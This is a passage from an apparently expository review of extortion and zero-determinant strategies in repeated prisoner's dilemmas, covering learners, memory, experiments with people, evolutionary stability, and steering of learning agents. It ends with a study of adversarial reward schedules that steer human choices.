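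If the target always cooperates, the only possible outcomes are CC and DC. The extortioner switches to defection with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11. It averages 41/11 (about 3.73), while the target averages 21/11 (about 1.91). Their gains over mutual defection are 30/11 and 10/11. If the target always defects, the two soon reach mutual defection and stay there, so each averages 1.

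The same ratio holds against every other strategy. The equation also implies that neither player's long-run average can fall below 1, so extortion, like constant defection, guarantees its user the security level over a long match. Tit-for-tat is the limiting case with a factor of 1 and forces equal long-run payoffs.

### Why the target gives in

Suppose the target cooperates at random in a fixed share of rounds. Against the extortioner above, the long-run averages are:

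| Target cooperates | Extortioner cooperates | Target's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 14% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 46% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A target that starts from constant defection and cooperates once loses a point, since it gets 0 instead of 1. The extortioner then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If it does, and the target has gone back to defecting, the target earns 5 instead of 1. The extortioner keeps cooperating with probability 1/2 each round, so a run of cooperation lasts two rounds on average and gives the target 8 extra points. The target's expected gain is therefore 8 × 7/26, or about 2.15 points, compared with the 1 point it lost.

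The incentive to cooperate also holds for a target that already always cooperates. If it defects once while the extortioner is cooperating, it gains 2 points, but the chance that the extortioner cooperates in the next round falls from 85% to 50%, and the target loses about 2.45 points over the following rounds. If it defects while the extortioner is defecting, it gains 1 point and later loses about 1.91. Constant cooperation is therefore a best response, and a target that only compares its own payoffs has no reason to stop cooperating.

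The target still ends up well below the 3 points per round of mutual cooperation. The two players together score at most 6 points in a round, so if the extortioner gains three times as much as the target over the 1 point of mutual defection, the target can't average more than 2. The extortioner gets its larger share by defecting in some rounds, which also reduces the total.

An extortioner using a factor of χ earns (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) against a fully cooperative target, which earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). As χ grows, these approach 4.33 and 1. Gilboa and Samet's "blackmailing" automaton has the same upper limit, since it too must leave the other player a little more than its security level. A high factor also weakens the target's incentive to start cooperating. The first cooperation gains the target a net 15/(1 + 4χ) points, which is 1.15 points for a factor of 3 and 0.37 for a factor of 10. A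 learner with noisy information about its own payoffs could easily miss the smaller gain.

### Where learners get stuck

A learner rewarded for each small step may still not reach the best strategy, because it could get stuck where every small change lowers its payoff but a large one would raise it. Press and Dyson had no proof that this never happens, but they simulated targets that climbed towards higher payoffs against an extortioner with a factor of 5, and all of them reached full cooperation, with payoffs of 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the target.

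Chen and Zinger later proved this. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, explain that the proof covers every zero-determinant strategy that makes the two payoffs rise together, and every path along which the target's payoff keeps rising until no small change in its strategy can improve it. The proof requires that the payoff for defecting against a cooperator plus the payoff for cooperating against a defector be more than twice the payoff for mutual defection and less than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. Here the sum is 5, which lies between 2 and 6.

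*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends the result to players who value later payoffs less. Its proof shows that there are no traps because, under the same condition, raising any of the target's four probabilities of cooperating never lowers its payoff. Cooperating in the first round can lower the target's payoff at the start of learning, but raises it once those four probabilities have risen.

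Outside this range, some targets do get stuck at mutual defection. Mirani and McAvoy tested a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, where two rounds of mutual defection are worth more than one round of exploiting plus one of being exploited. They ran 100 zero-determinant strategies against learners with random starting points. Against every strategy, some learners settled at mutual defection, about 15% on average.

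Even with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a target can get stuck if the fixed player uses a memory-one strategy that isn't zero-determinant. Zero-determinant strategies are a small subset of memory-one strategies, since choosing three of the probabilities determines the fourth. Against the strategy (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), Mirani and McAvoy's learner could have earned 2.57 by cooperating, but from about 61% of starting points it ended up defecting and earned 1.06. The fixed player got 0.99 instead of 3.29. Making cooperation the target's best response may therefore not be enough to get cooperation, because the target also has to find that response.

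The match also has to be long enough. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, show that extortion strategies exist only if the probability of another round is above some threshold. For a factor of 3 and the payoffs used here, the threshold is 9/13, or about 69%, and the extortioner has to defect in the first round.

### What the shorter memory decides

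Press and Dyson prove that a target can't escape by using a longer memory, and they conclude that the player with the shortest memory "in effect sets the rules of the game".

Suppose the strategist remembers only the last round and the target remembers a thousand. After mutual cooperation (CC), the target sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, depending on what happened long before. The strategist's next move depends only on the last outcome and chance, not on that older history. If the target cooperates after three-quarters of all CC rounds, a memory-one player that cooperates after CC with probability 3/4 will produce the same shares of outcomes, provided it also cooperates as often as the target does after CD, DC and DD. Both players' average payoffs are then the same as with the original target. Changing strategy on every move doesn't help the target either, because the strategist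 must still switch to defection as often as it switches away from it in the long run.

Press credits the economist Drew Fudenberg with a simpler way to see this. Nothing physically connects one round of a repeated game to the next, so a player has a reason to take the past into account only if the opponent does.

The argument also holds for longer memories. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*, prove that in an infinitely repeated game, a player facing an opponent who remembers *k* rounds always has a best response that uses only the last *k* rounds, though against some opponents a shorter memory is not enough. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) similarly finds that learners reach the same optimal strategy whether their memory is as long as the opponent's or longer.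 *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2020) extends zero-determinant strategies to players who remember two rounds.

The shorter memory determines what information about the past is useful, but not who earns more, so "sets the rules" is too strong a phrase for this result. A player that always cooperates uses no memory, and a constant defector earns 5 points a round against it. *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity* (2016) also points out that the two versions of the target earn the same on average over all possible histories, but not necessarily after a particular one. In a match of known length, even the averages can differ. Against tit-for-tat over 200 rounds, for example, a player who remembers only the last few rounds can't time the final defection.

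Extra memory also helps a player who doesn't know which opponent it is facing. Suppose one possible opponent cooperates 90% of the time whatever happens, and another cooperates 90% of the time after the player cooperates but only 10% after it defects. The best strategy against the first is to always defect, which averages 4.6 a round, while the best against the second is to always cooperate, which averages 2.7. Either opponent can produce any outcome in a single round, so no memory-one strategy gets the best payoff against both. A player with a longer memory can defect for a while, count the replies and then settle on the right strategy. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) tested this on 152 pairs of memory-one opponents. A strategy with a longer memory never did worse than the best memory-one strategy and often did better.

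Adami and Hintze add that a player with a longer memory could recognise copies of itself by their moves, and cooperate with them while extorting others. Such a player would be vulnerable to imitators, and its advantage matters mainly in evolving populations. Press and Dyson's proof assumes that the strategist never changes its rule, so a target that can persuade the strategist to abandon extortion isn't bound by the equation that extortion enforces.

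### Refusing the split

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of target. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and ignores the other player's score and strategy, which makes it a naive learner. A player with a theory of mind believes that its opponent also has a strategy and could change it in response to what the player does. In the Edge discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the name "evolutionary" because evolution requires a population and a single player can only adapt.

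This belief gives the target a reason to refuse. It can defect every round, which brings both players down to 1 point a round, and hope that the extortioner will offer better terms. The repeated prisoner's dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game in which the extortioner makes the offer. With a factor of 3, the target loses 0.91 points a round by refusing, while the extortioner loses 2.73.

Refusal can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. Suppose the target refuses for the first 20 rounds of a 200-round match and then gives in if nothing has changed. It loses about 18 points by refusing. If the extortioner switches to fair play after those 20 rounds, the target gains 1.09 points in each of the other 180, about 196 in total. Refusing is therefore worthwhile on average if its chance of success is above about 9%.

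The extortioner can make a similar calculation. It loses 40 points by holding out for 20 rounds instead of agreeing to mutual cooperation at once. If the target then gives in, the extortioner gains about 131 points over the rest of the match. Assuming it would otherwise agree to cooperate from round 21, it should hold out if it thinks the target's chance of giving in is above about 31%. Each player's best choice depends on how stubborn it believes the other to be, so the payoffs alone don't determine who gives way.

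The refusal is useless if the extortioner isn't paying attention. The target then does best to cooperate, however well it understands the situation. An extortioner would therefore like the target to believe that its rule is fixed, and a target would like to be known for refusing. As with Gilboa and Samet's automaton, the advantage goes to whoever can commit first. Press and Dyson advise an extortioner who suspects that the target has a theory of mind to keep watching for signs of refusal and lower its factor if necessary, perhaps to 1.

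A target must also recognise extortion before it can respond to it. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) examines whether someone who knows a player's four probabilities can tell if it is trying to extort. This is easy in theory, because with the payoffs here an extortioner has *p*₄ = 0, *p*₁ below 1, and *p*₂ + *p*₃ = 1.5*p*₁ − 0.5. But the target has to estimate the probabilities from the other player's moves. After 100 rounds that follow mutual cooperation, its estimate of *p*₁ would still typically be off by about 4 percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish exact extortion from a similar strategy.

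A player can refuse an unequal split without having any beliefs about the opponent, for example by playing tit-for-tat. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, notes that tit-for-tat ends up in mutual defection with an extortioner, just like a player who deliberately rejects the split. Tit-for-tat forces equal gains and the extortioner forces a ratio of 3 to 1, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation once the extortioner switches to a fairer strategy and cooperates. Shulman suggests treating a player with a theory of mind as also following a single strategy, one with a very long memory that looks like various short-memory strategies for a while.

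### When both players know the trick

Two extortioners do no better, because if each insists on three times the other's gain, both gains must be zero. Starting from mutual cooperation, two players who use the strategy worked out above reach mutual defection after about seven rounds on average, and neither cooperates again. An extortioner gains only against a player who gives in, and it is less likely to meet such a player as more players adopt extortion.

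Press and Dyson suggest that two players who understand zero-determinant strategies could instead each fix the other's average score at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Neither could then raise its own score by defecting, but either could lower the other's without losing anything, as long as the other's strategy stayed the same. Press therefore proposed a "treaty" under which a player whose score drops may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Tit-for-tat responds in the next round, whereas the treaty gives the players time to negotiate before anyone retaliates. But it works only if both keep monitoring their scores and are willing to change their strategies, while extortion works best when the extortioner ignores its score and won't change its strategy.

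## How extortion and reciprocity fare with people and in evolving populations

An extortioner gets its larger share only if the target gives in. A naive learner does, but people may not, either because they care how the points are split or because they don't discover in time that cooperating would earn them more points. In a population, an extortioner also has to play against other extortioners, who don't give in.

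### People against extortionate and generous programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg played 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, or ten cents per point in the game used here. The researchers didn't tell them how long the game would last or whether they were playing a person or a program.

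Each student faced one of four programs. The strong extortioner enforced a factor of 3 and the mild one a factor of 1.5. The two generous programs began by cooperating and always cooperated again after mutual cooperation. They also enforced a fixed ratio, but between the amounts by which the two players fell short of the mutual-cooperation payoff. The strongly generous program's shortfall was three times the student's, and the mildly generous one's was 1.5 times. A student could earn the most against any of the four by always cooperating. The strong extortioner would then have averaged 3.73 points a round, and the generous programs 3.

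The extortioners outscored their opponents, as the theory requires, but earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 1.92 points a round and the mild one 2.08, while the mildly generous program averaged 2.35 and the strongly generous one 2.37. Judging by their total earnings, students averaged about 1.28 points a round against the strong extortioner and about 2.80 against the strongly generous program.

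The extortioners did worse because students cooperated with them in 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous programs. The strong extortioner would have matched the strongly generous program's 2.37 points if a student had cooperated at random in just 43% of rounds. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, and fewer than 14% always did. Of those facing a generous program, one in 30 never cooperated and more than 63% always did.

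Hilbe and colleagues estimate that when a student cut cooperation by 10%, the student lost 0.11 points a round and the strong extortioner lost 0.29. They interpret the withheld cooperation as punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The students may also not have had time to learn that cooperating raised their scores, though the researchers consider this explanation insufficient because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

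But simply copying the other player could produce much of the same pattern. The students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. A generous program starts by cooperating, so a student who copies it soon settles into mutual cooperation. An extortioner starts by defecting and never cooperates after mutual defection, so a student who copies it never starts cooperating. Such a student would punish extortion without noticing the unequal split.

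### When extortion earns more

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether more time and knowledge of the opponent would change the result. They used the strong extortioner and the strongly generous program from the German experiment, with 256 students at Zhejiang University. Half of the students played about 60 rounds and half about 500. The researchers told half of each group that they faced a fixed computer program, and the rest only that they faced a fixed opponent. That made eight groups of 32 students, and the programs' earnings compared as follows:

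| | Students knew it was a program | Students didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | No significant difference | Generous program earned more |
| **500 rounds** | Extortioner earned more | Generous program earned more |

In the long game where students knew they were playing a program, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated with the two about equally often, in 68% and 65% of rounds. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

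The extra rounds probably helped because the extortioner's replies are partly random. A student who has been defecting and cooperates once loses a point, and 46% of the time the extortioner doesn't cooperate in return, so students need several attempts to see that cooperating raises their score on average. But the extra rounds weren't enough on their own, since students who didn't know they were playing a program cooperated less with the extortioner as the 500 rounds went on.

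The experiment doesn't show why knowing about the program mattered. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. Another possible explanation is that refusing to cooperate is pointless if the opponent can't change its strategy, and "a fixed computer program" makes this clearer than "a fixed opponent". To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to test students against a person who visibly commits to a fixed strategy. They leave open whether people would treat such a person like a program. The researchers gave every student pen and paper to record the moves, which may have made learning easier than in the German experiment.

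### People who extort

A program did the extorting in both experiments. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) let people try it in an experiment with 112 students at the University of Trento. They know of only one earlier study that looked for extortion by human players, by Becks and Milinski, which found it only when the player who earned more received a bonus.

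D'Arcangelo and colleagues used a trust game, in which extortion is easier to discover than in the prisoner's dilemma. The first player does best to cooperate if the second cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The second player earns 4 from mutual cooperation and more from defecting against a cooperator. "Extortion" here means earning more than 4 from a partner who plays a best response, and it doesn't require a fixed ratio between the players' gains. The second player can extort by cooperating often enough, say in 75% of rounds, and defecting in the rest.

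The students kept their roles but changed partners every round. In one version, the first player saw only what her current partner had done in the previous round. In the other, she saw how often he had cooperated in all earlier rounds. With the full record, 10 of the 29 second players averaged more than 4. When the students instead submitted simple strategies for a computer to play, 17 of 29 did. Without the full record, none of the 27 second players averaged more than 4, whether they played themselves or submitted strategies.

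A first player who sees only the last move can't distinguish someone who cooperates 75% of the time and has just defected from someone who always defects. If she tolerates the defection, her partners do best by always defecting, so she has to punish it. Most of these first players therefore played tit-for-tat, which makes extortion unprofitable. A first player who sees her partner's record can cooperate with anyone above some standard and reject the rest. The most common standard was 50% cooperation, and none of those who submitted strategies insisted on full cooperation. Seeing the record protected first players from constant defectors, but it also let second players build a reputation for cooperating just enough to be accepted.

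Refusing was also less attractive than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A first player who rejected a 75% cooperator bore the loss herself, but if he then cooperated more, his later partners would get most of the benefit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will extort when they can do so openly, but weaker evidence about how a long-term partner would react.

### Making a fair split the extortioner's best choice

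The German students withheld cooperation from programs that couldn't learn from the refusal, but an extortioner that adjusts its strategy to raise its payoff can. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) calls a fixed strategy "unbending" if an extortioner earns less against it by demanding a higher factor.

A generous strategy that always loses twice as much as its opponent, compared with mutual cooperation, is unbending. Suppose it meets an extortioner with a factor of 3. The extortioner's rule makes its gain over 1 three times the other's gain, and the generous rule makes the other's shortfall from 3 twice the extortioner's. Only one pair of payoffs satisfies both rules, 2.2 for the extortioner and 1.4 for the generous player. The same calculation for other factors gives:

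| Extortioner's factor | Extortioner against a constant cooperator | Extortioner against the generous strategy | Generous strategy against the extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

An extortioner earns more by raising its extortion factor against a constant cooperator, but earns less by raising it against the generous strategy, so its best choice there is to move towards a fair split. No other strategy could earn it more than 3 points a round, because the generous rule would then give the other player more than 3 too, and the two can't share more than 6.

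Tit-for-tat is a limiting case. It holds an extortioner to 1 point a round whatever the factor, so an extortioner that lowers its factor from 3 to 2 gains nothing and has no reason to lower it further. Against the generous strategy, the same change gains it 0.13 points a round. An extortioner that improves in small steps can therefore learn fairness more easily against the generous strategy than against tit-for-tat. Chen and Fu show that win-stay/lose-shift is unbending only when two rounds of mutual defection are worth more than one round of exploiting plus one of being exploited, which is not the case with the payoffs used here.

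An unbending player earns less than it could while the extortioner is still learning. Against an extortion factor of 3, the generous player earns 1.40 points a round but could get 1.91 by always cooperating, and a naive learner would give in for the extra 0.51. Press and Dyson fixed the extortioner and let the target learn, while Chen and Fu mainly do the reverse, so each result favours the player who doesn't adapt. When Chen and Fu let both players learn, the unbending player could still bring about fairness and cooperation as long as it stayed partly unbending. They acknowledge that real people may give up too quickly, especially when the extortioner has more power or gets a bonus for winning.

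### Why extortioners fail in a population

In an evolving population, strategies that earn more become more common, so a successful extortioner increasingly meets copies of itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that evolution would favour extortion because it earned more in their long game, but their extortioners played only against people, many of whom gave in.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare newcomer can do as well as the residents do. (If a newcomer ties with them against residents, the residents must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.) Adami and Hintze point out that extortion fails this test, because extortioners earn 1 against each other while a cooperator earns more than 1 against them. With a factor of 3, the long-run averages are:

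| Other strategy | Extortioner against it | It against the extortioner | It against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| Generous, losing twice as much | 2.20 | 1.40 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Extortioners and constant cooperators can coexist. When extortioners are rare, they spread because they earn 3.73 from cooperators, who earn 3 from each other. When extortioners are common, they mostly meet each other and earn 1, so cooperators do better. The two strategies earn the same when extortioners make up four-ninths of the population.

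Win-stay/lose-shift loses every match against an extortioner but still takes over the population. Against an extortioner it earns 1.45, while another extortioner would earn 1. Against its own kind it earns 3, while an extortioner would earn 2.36. Its average payoff is therefore higher in any mixture of the two. Adami and Hintze found that win-stay/lose-shift also displaces the strategy that fixes its opponent's payoff at 2. That strategy beats win-stay/lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but in their calculations it died out from every starting share they tried, and simulations with 1,024 players gave the same result.

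Win-stay/lose-shift defeats extortioners but is vulnerable to constant defectors. With the payoffs used here, a constant defector alternately earns 5 and 1 against it, averaging 3, which is also what two win-stay/lose-shift players each earn together. Against a defector, another defector earns 1 and a win-stay/lose-shift player averages 0.5, so defectors have a small advantage that grows as they spread.

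A controlling strategy would do better if the players using it could recognise each other. Adami and Hintze consider players who carry a visible tag, cooperate with others who have it, and use the payoff-fixing strategy on everyone else. Against constant defectors, these players take over if they start with more than 20% of the population. But if the defectors also recognise and cooperate with each other, the tagged players need to start with more than 69%.

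Extortion does better in very small populations. With only two players, an extortioner never meets another extortioner and never earns less than its rival. By a condition that Chen and Fu use for finite populations, selection favours the generous strategy in the table over the extortioner in populations of at least four, but favours constant cooperators over the extortioner only in populations of more than 22.

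### Partners, rivals and the spread of generosity

Game theorists distinguish partner strategies from rival strategies. A partner keeps cooperating with anyone who does the same and never lets the other player average more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. It may still earn less than the other player. A rival never earns less than the other player in the long run, although both may do badly. Generous strategies are partners, while extortioners and constant defectors are rivals. Tit-for-tat is both, at least if nobody makes mistakes.

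A rival aims to win each match, but reproduction in a large population depends on total points. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied which zero-determinant strategies can resist every possible newcomer. They call a strategy robust if any single newcomer's chance of taking over a population of *N* is at most 1 in *N*, the chance it would have by luck alone. They assume weak selection, so payoffs have only a small effect on which strategies others copy.

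The most dangerous newcomers cooperate with each other but sometimes defect against the residents. Suppose each meeting between a newcomer and a generous resident lowers the newcomer's payoff by some amount compared with mutual cooperation, and lowers the resident's by *f* times as much. While newcomers are rare, they do worse than residents, because nearly everyone they meet is a resident. They do better once their share of the population passes 1/(1 + *f*), which is a quarter if *f* is 3, a third if it is 2, and two-fifths if it is 1.5. A few newcomers can reach a low threshold by luck, so residents mustn't be so generous that *f* is large.

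Stewart and Plotkin prove that, in a population of *N* players, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust exactly when *f* is at most (2*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1). This limit is 1.73 for ten players and approaches 2 in large populations. The mildly generous program in the German experiment is therefore robust in any population of five or more, while the strongly generous one, with *f* = 3, is never robust. Stewart and Plotkin also show that, with more than two players, a suitable generous strategy can displace any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't fully cooperate with copies of itself, including every extortioner.

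In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When players could try any memory-one strategy, larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. In very small populations, extortioners were common and generous players nearly absent. The success of generosity depends on having enough players and on generous players limiting how much loss they accept.

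### Why selfish learning is unstable

A naive learner comes to cooperate with an extortioner because, under the extortioner's fixed rule, the learner scores more by cooperating. When two naive learners meet, neither provides that incentive. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated such pairs in a prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each learner started with a random memory-one strategy, tried small changes and kept those that raised its own payoff. Only about 6% of pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

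The researchers compared this with "fairness-mediated team learning". When the two players' payoffs are close, a team learner mostly keeps changes that raise their total. When the payoffs are far apart, it mostly keeps changes that reduce the difference. When one player learned this way and the other was selfish, most pairs ended up cooperating.

Suppose both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the total by sometimes cooperating. It loses points at first, but it can make its cooperation depend on what the other player does. Once cooperation is the selfish learner's best response, that learner starts cooperating too. Both of the team learner's aims are necessary. Selfish partners exploited learners that aimed only to raise the total, and learners that aimed only for fairness reached equal but low payoffs.

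McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with the more successful rule spreading. If players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies before the comparison, selfish learning won, because the team learner had taken the initial loss without yet getting the benefit. With more than about 60 chances, team learning took over even when it started at one player in 1,000. Selfish learning can survive in games where selfish pairs already reach the highest possible total, since a fairer division doesn't raise the average payoff. The competition included only these two rules, so it shows that selfish learning can be displaced, but not that team learning would resist every other rule.

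The German experiment also fits selfish learning poorly. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that students cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds against the two strong programs. By the last three rounds, the rate had risen to 85% with the generous program but only to 33% with the extortioner. Selfish learners should have learned to cooperate equally with both. Simulated team learners, like the students, did not fully cooperate with the extortioner, because doing so would have made the payoffs very unequal.

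### What reciprocity has to remember

Reciprocity also requires memory. A tit-for-tat player with one partner has to remember only that partner's last move, but a player who meets 20 partners in turn has to remember each one's last move without mixing them up.

Even rare memory errors greatly reduce cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, because one wrongly remembered defection can start them retaliating in turn. If each misremembers the other's last move 5% of the time, each cooperates half the time in the long run and averages 2.25 points instead of 3. A lower error rate only delays this result.

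Forgiveness can partly make up for poor memory. If both players instead overlook a third of the defections they remember, at the same 5% error rate, they cooperate in about 92% of rounds and average 2.91 points. A third is about the most they can overlook, because beyond that an opponent would gain from a single defection. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* likewise attributes the stability of generous tit-for-tat under noise to forgiveness, which prevents cascades of retaliation.

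In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) tested how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma when another task occupies their memory. Some students played without interruption, while others played a round of the card-matching game Memory between moves. Without interruption, most students used strategies resembling win-stay/lose-shift, which requires remembering both players' last moves. With the second task, more of them used generous tit-for-tat, which requires remembering only the other player's last move. Students who kept to the more demanding strategy did better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse at Memory, as one would expect if the two games competed for the same limited memory capacity.

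Evolutionary models have mostly given players a memory of one round. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* attributes this focus to the bounded rationality of individual organisms. Longer memory can matter more in a population than in a single match, because it affects how well a strategy does against its own kind. But it doesn't undermine the robust generous strategies, because Stewart and Plotkin show that newcomers with any length of memory face the same limit: they can't average more than 3 points with each other. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* reports that dividing players into groups favours both partnership and rivalry when players have long memories.

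## Steering agents that learn, and how mutual steering can produce cooperation

An extortioner fixes its rule and waits for the target to adapt. A more active strategist can plan the whole course of the target's learning, because a learning rule is itself a cognitive limit. A naive learner shifts toward whatever behaviour has recently brought higher rewards, and in a two-player game the other player largely determines those rewards. A strategist who knows the learning rule can therefore work out which sequence of rewards will lead the learner to a particular habit. Computer scientists use the term opponent shaping for choosing actions based on how they affect what another agent learns.

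What a strategist can teach a learner depends on whether the learner compares whole strategies or single moves. The targets in Press and Dyson's simulations compared whole strategies, each over a long match, so the extortioner's replies counted and the targets learned to cooperate. A learner that compares single moves soon defects almost every time, because defection scores more in any single round. Nobody can extort this learner, since the other player gets no more than about 1 point a round, but tit-for-tat can't teach it to cooperate either.

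### What a strategist can earn from a no-regret learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied two-player games of any kind in which the learner compares single moves. They assume that the learner has no regret, meaning that over a long match it earns almost as much per round as the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the other player. Fictitious play doesn't have this property. The hider who exploits a fictitious-play seeker wins 0.5 points a round, while a seeker who always looked in the same place would have broken even.

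Against any no-regret learner, the strategist can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn if it could publicly commit to a mix of actions and the learner then chose a best response. This value is never lower than the strategist's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and it is often higher. The strategist plays the mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best reply. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount on average, so a no-regret learner can use other replies only in a vanishing share of rounds. The strategist has to know the payoffs but not the learner's algorithm. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

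Deng and colleagues also prove that the strategist can't get more than this in constant-sum games such as hide-and-seek, or against a learner with only two actions. The same limit applies if the learner meets a stronger guarantee called no swap regret, which means it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its actions with another whenever it played the first.

Many popular algorithms lack the stronger guarantee. They are "mean-based", which means that they nearly always choose the action that would have earned the most in total so far. A game from the same paper, here with one small payoff set at 0.01, shows how a strategist can exploit this. The strategist chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

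| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle, so the strategist can't earn more than 0 by committing to a mix. In a match of 1,000 rounds, it can instead play Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The learner settles on Left during the first half. After the switch, Left loses its small lead within about five rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is almost 500 points behind because of the first half, so the learner moves to Right and stays there. The strategist earns 2 points in each of the last 495 rounds or so, an average of 0.99 per round over the match.

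The learner earns about zero in total. It would also have earned zero by always choosing Middle or always choosing Right, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 495 points more by playing Middle in the 495 rounds when it played Right. A learner with no swap regret avoids such losses. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that only this guarantee protects a learner in every game. Against any algorithm without it, a strategist can beat the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in some game.

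A mean-based learner's running totals play the same role as the internal state of an automaton. The strategist can calculate how each of its moves will change the totals, and therefore predict which action the learner will choose next. Deng and colleagues reduce finding the best plan to finding a path through the space of possible totals, but they leave open how to solve that problem.

A strategist may also have to discover its best commitment by playing. In one game from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against a learner with no swap regret. In that game, the learner that better resists exploitation is therefore easier to figure out. The basic guarantee that a strategist can get at least its Stackelberg value may fail when there are several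 learners, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two.

### Steering people's choices

Nobody knows exactly how people learn, so a strategist needs a model of it. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built one by training a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what it has seen, to predict people's choices in ordinary versions of a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, because training it directly on people would have taken far too many trials.

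In one task, a person repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and a smiling or sad face showed whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It tried to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Over the whole task it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could influence the person only through when it assigned them.

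Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on simulated Q-learners, which keep an estimate of each action's value and adjust it after every reward. The adversary got them to choose the target in 73.4% of trials, about as often as in earlier work by researchers who knew the learning rule. To test the method on people, the team trained the predictive network on data from 484 earlier participants and recruited 157 new ones online. The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected from equal rewards.

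The method works because people see only the result of the square they choose. The adversary mostly placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. An opponent who defects in the rounds that a tit-for-tat player doesn't check also exploits what the other player doesn't see, but the adversary influences where the person looks next as well. Against Q-learners, a few early rewards were enough to keep the target's share of choices at 70% to 80%. The adversary then used up the other square's rewards towards the end, while rewarding the target more often to cancel their effect. The adversary could not have steered a person who chose at random, and that person would have collected an average of 25 of the 50 rewards under any schedule.

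The adversary did better against the predictive network than against people, getting the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. The network had also learned only from ordinary play, so its predictions may be less accurate for the unusual reward patterns an adversary creates.

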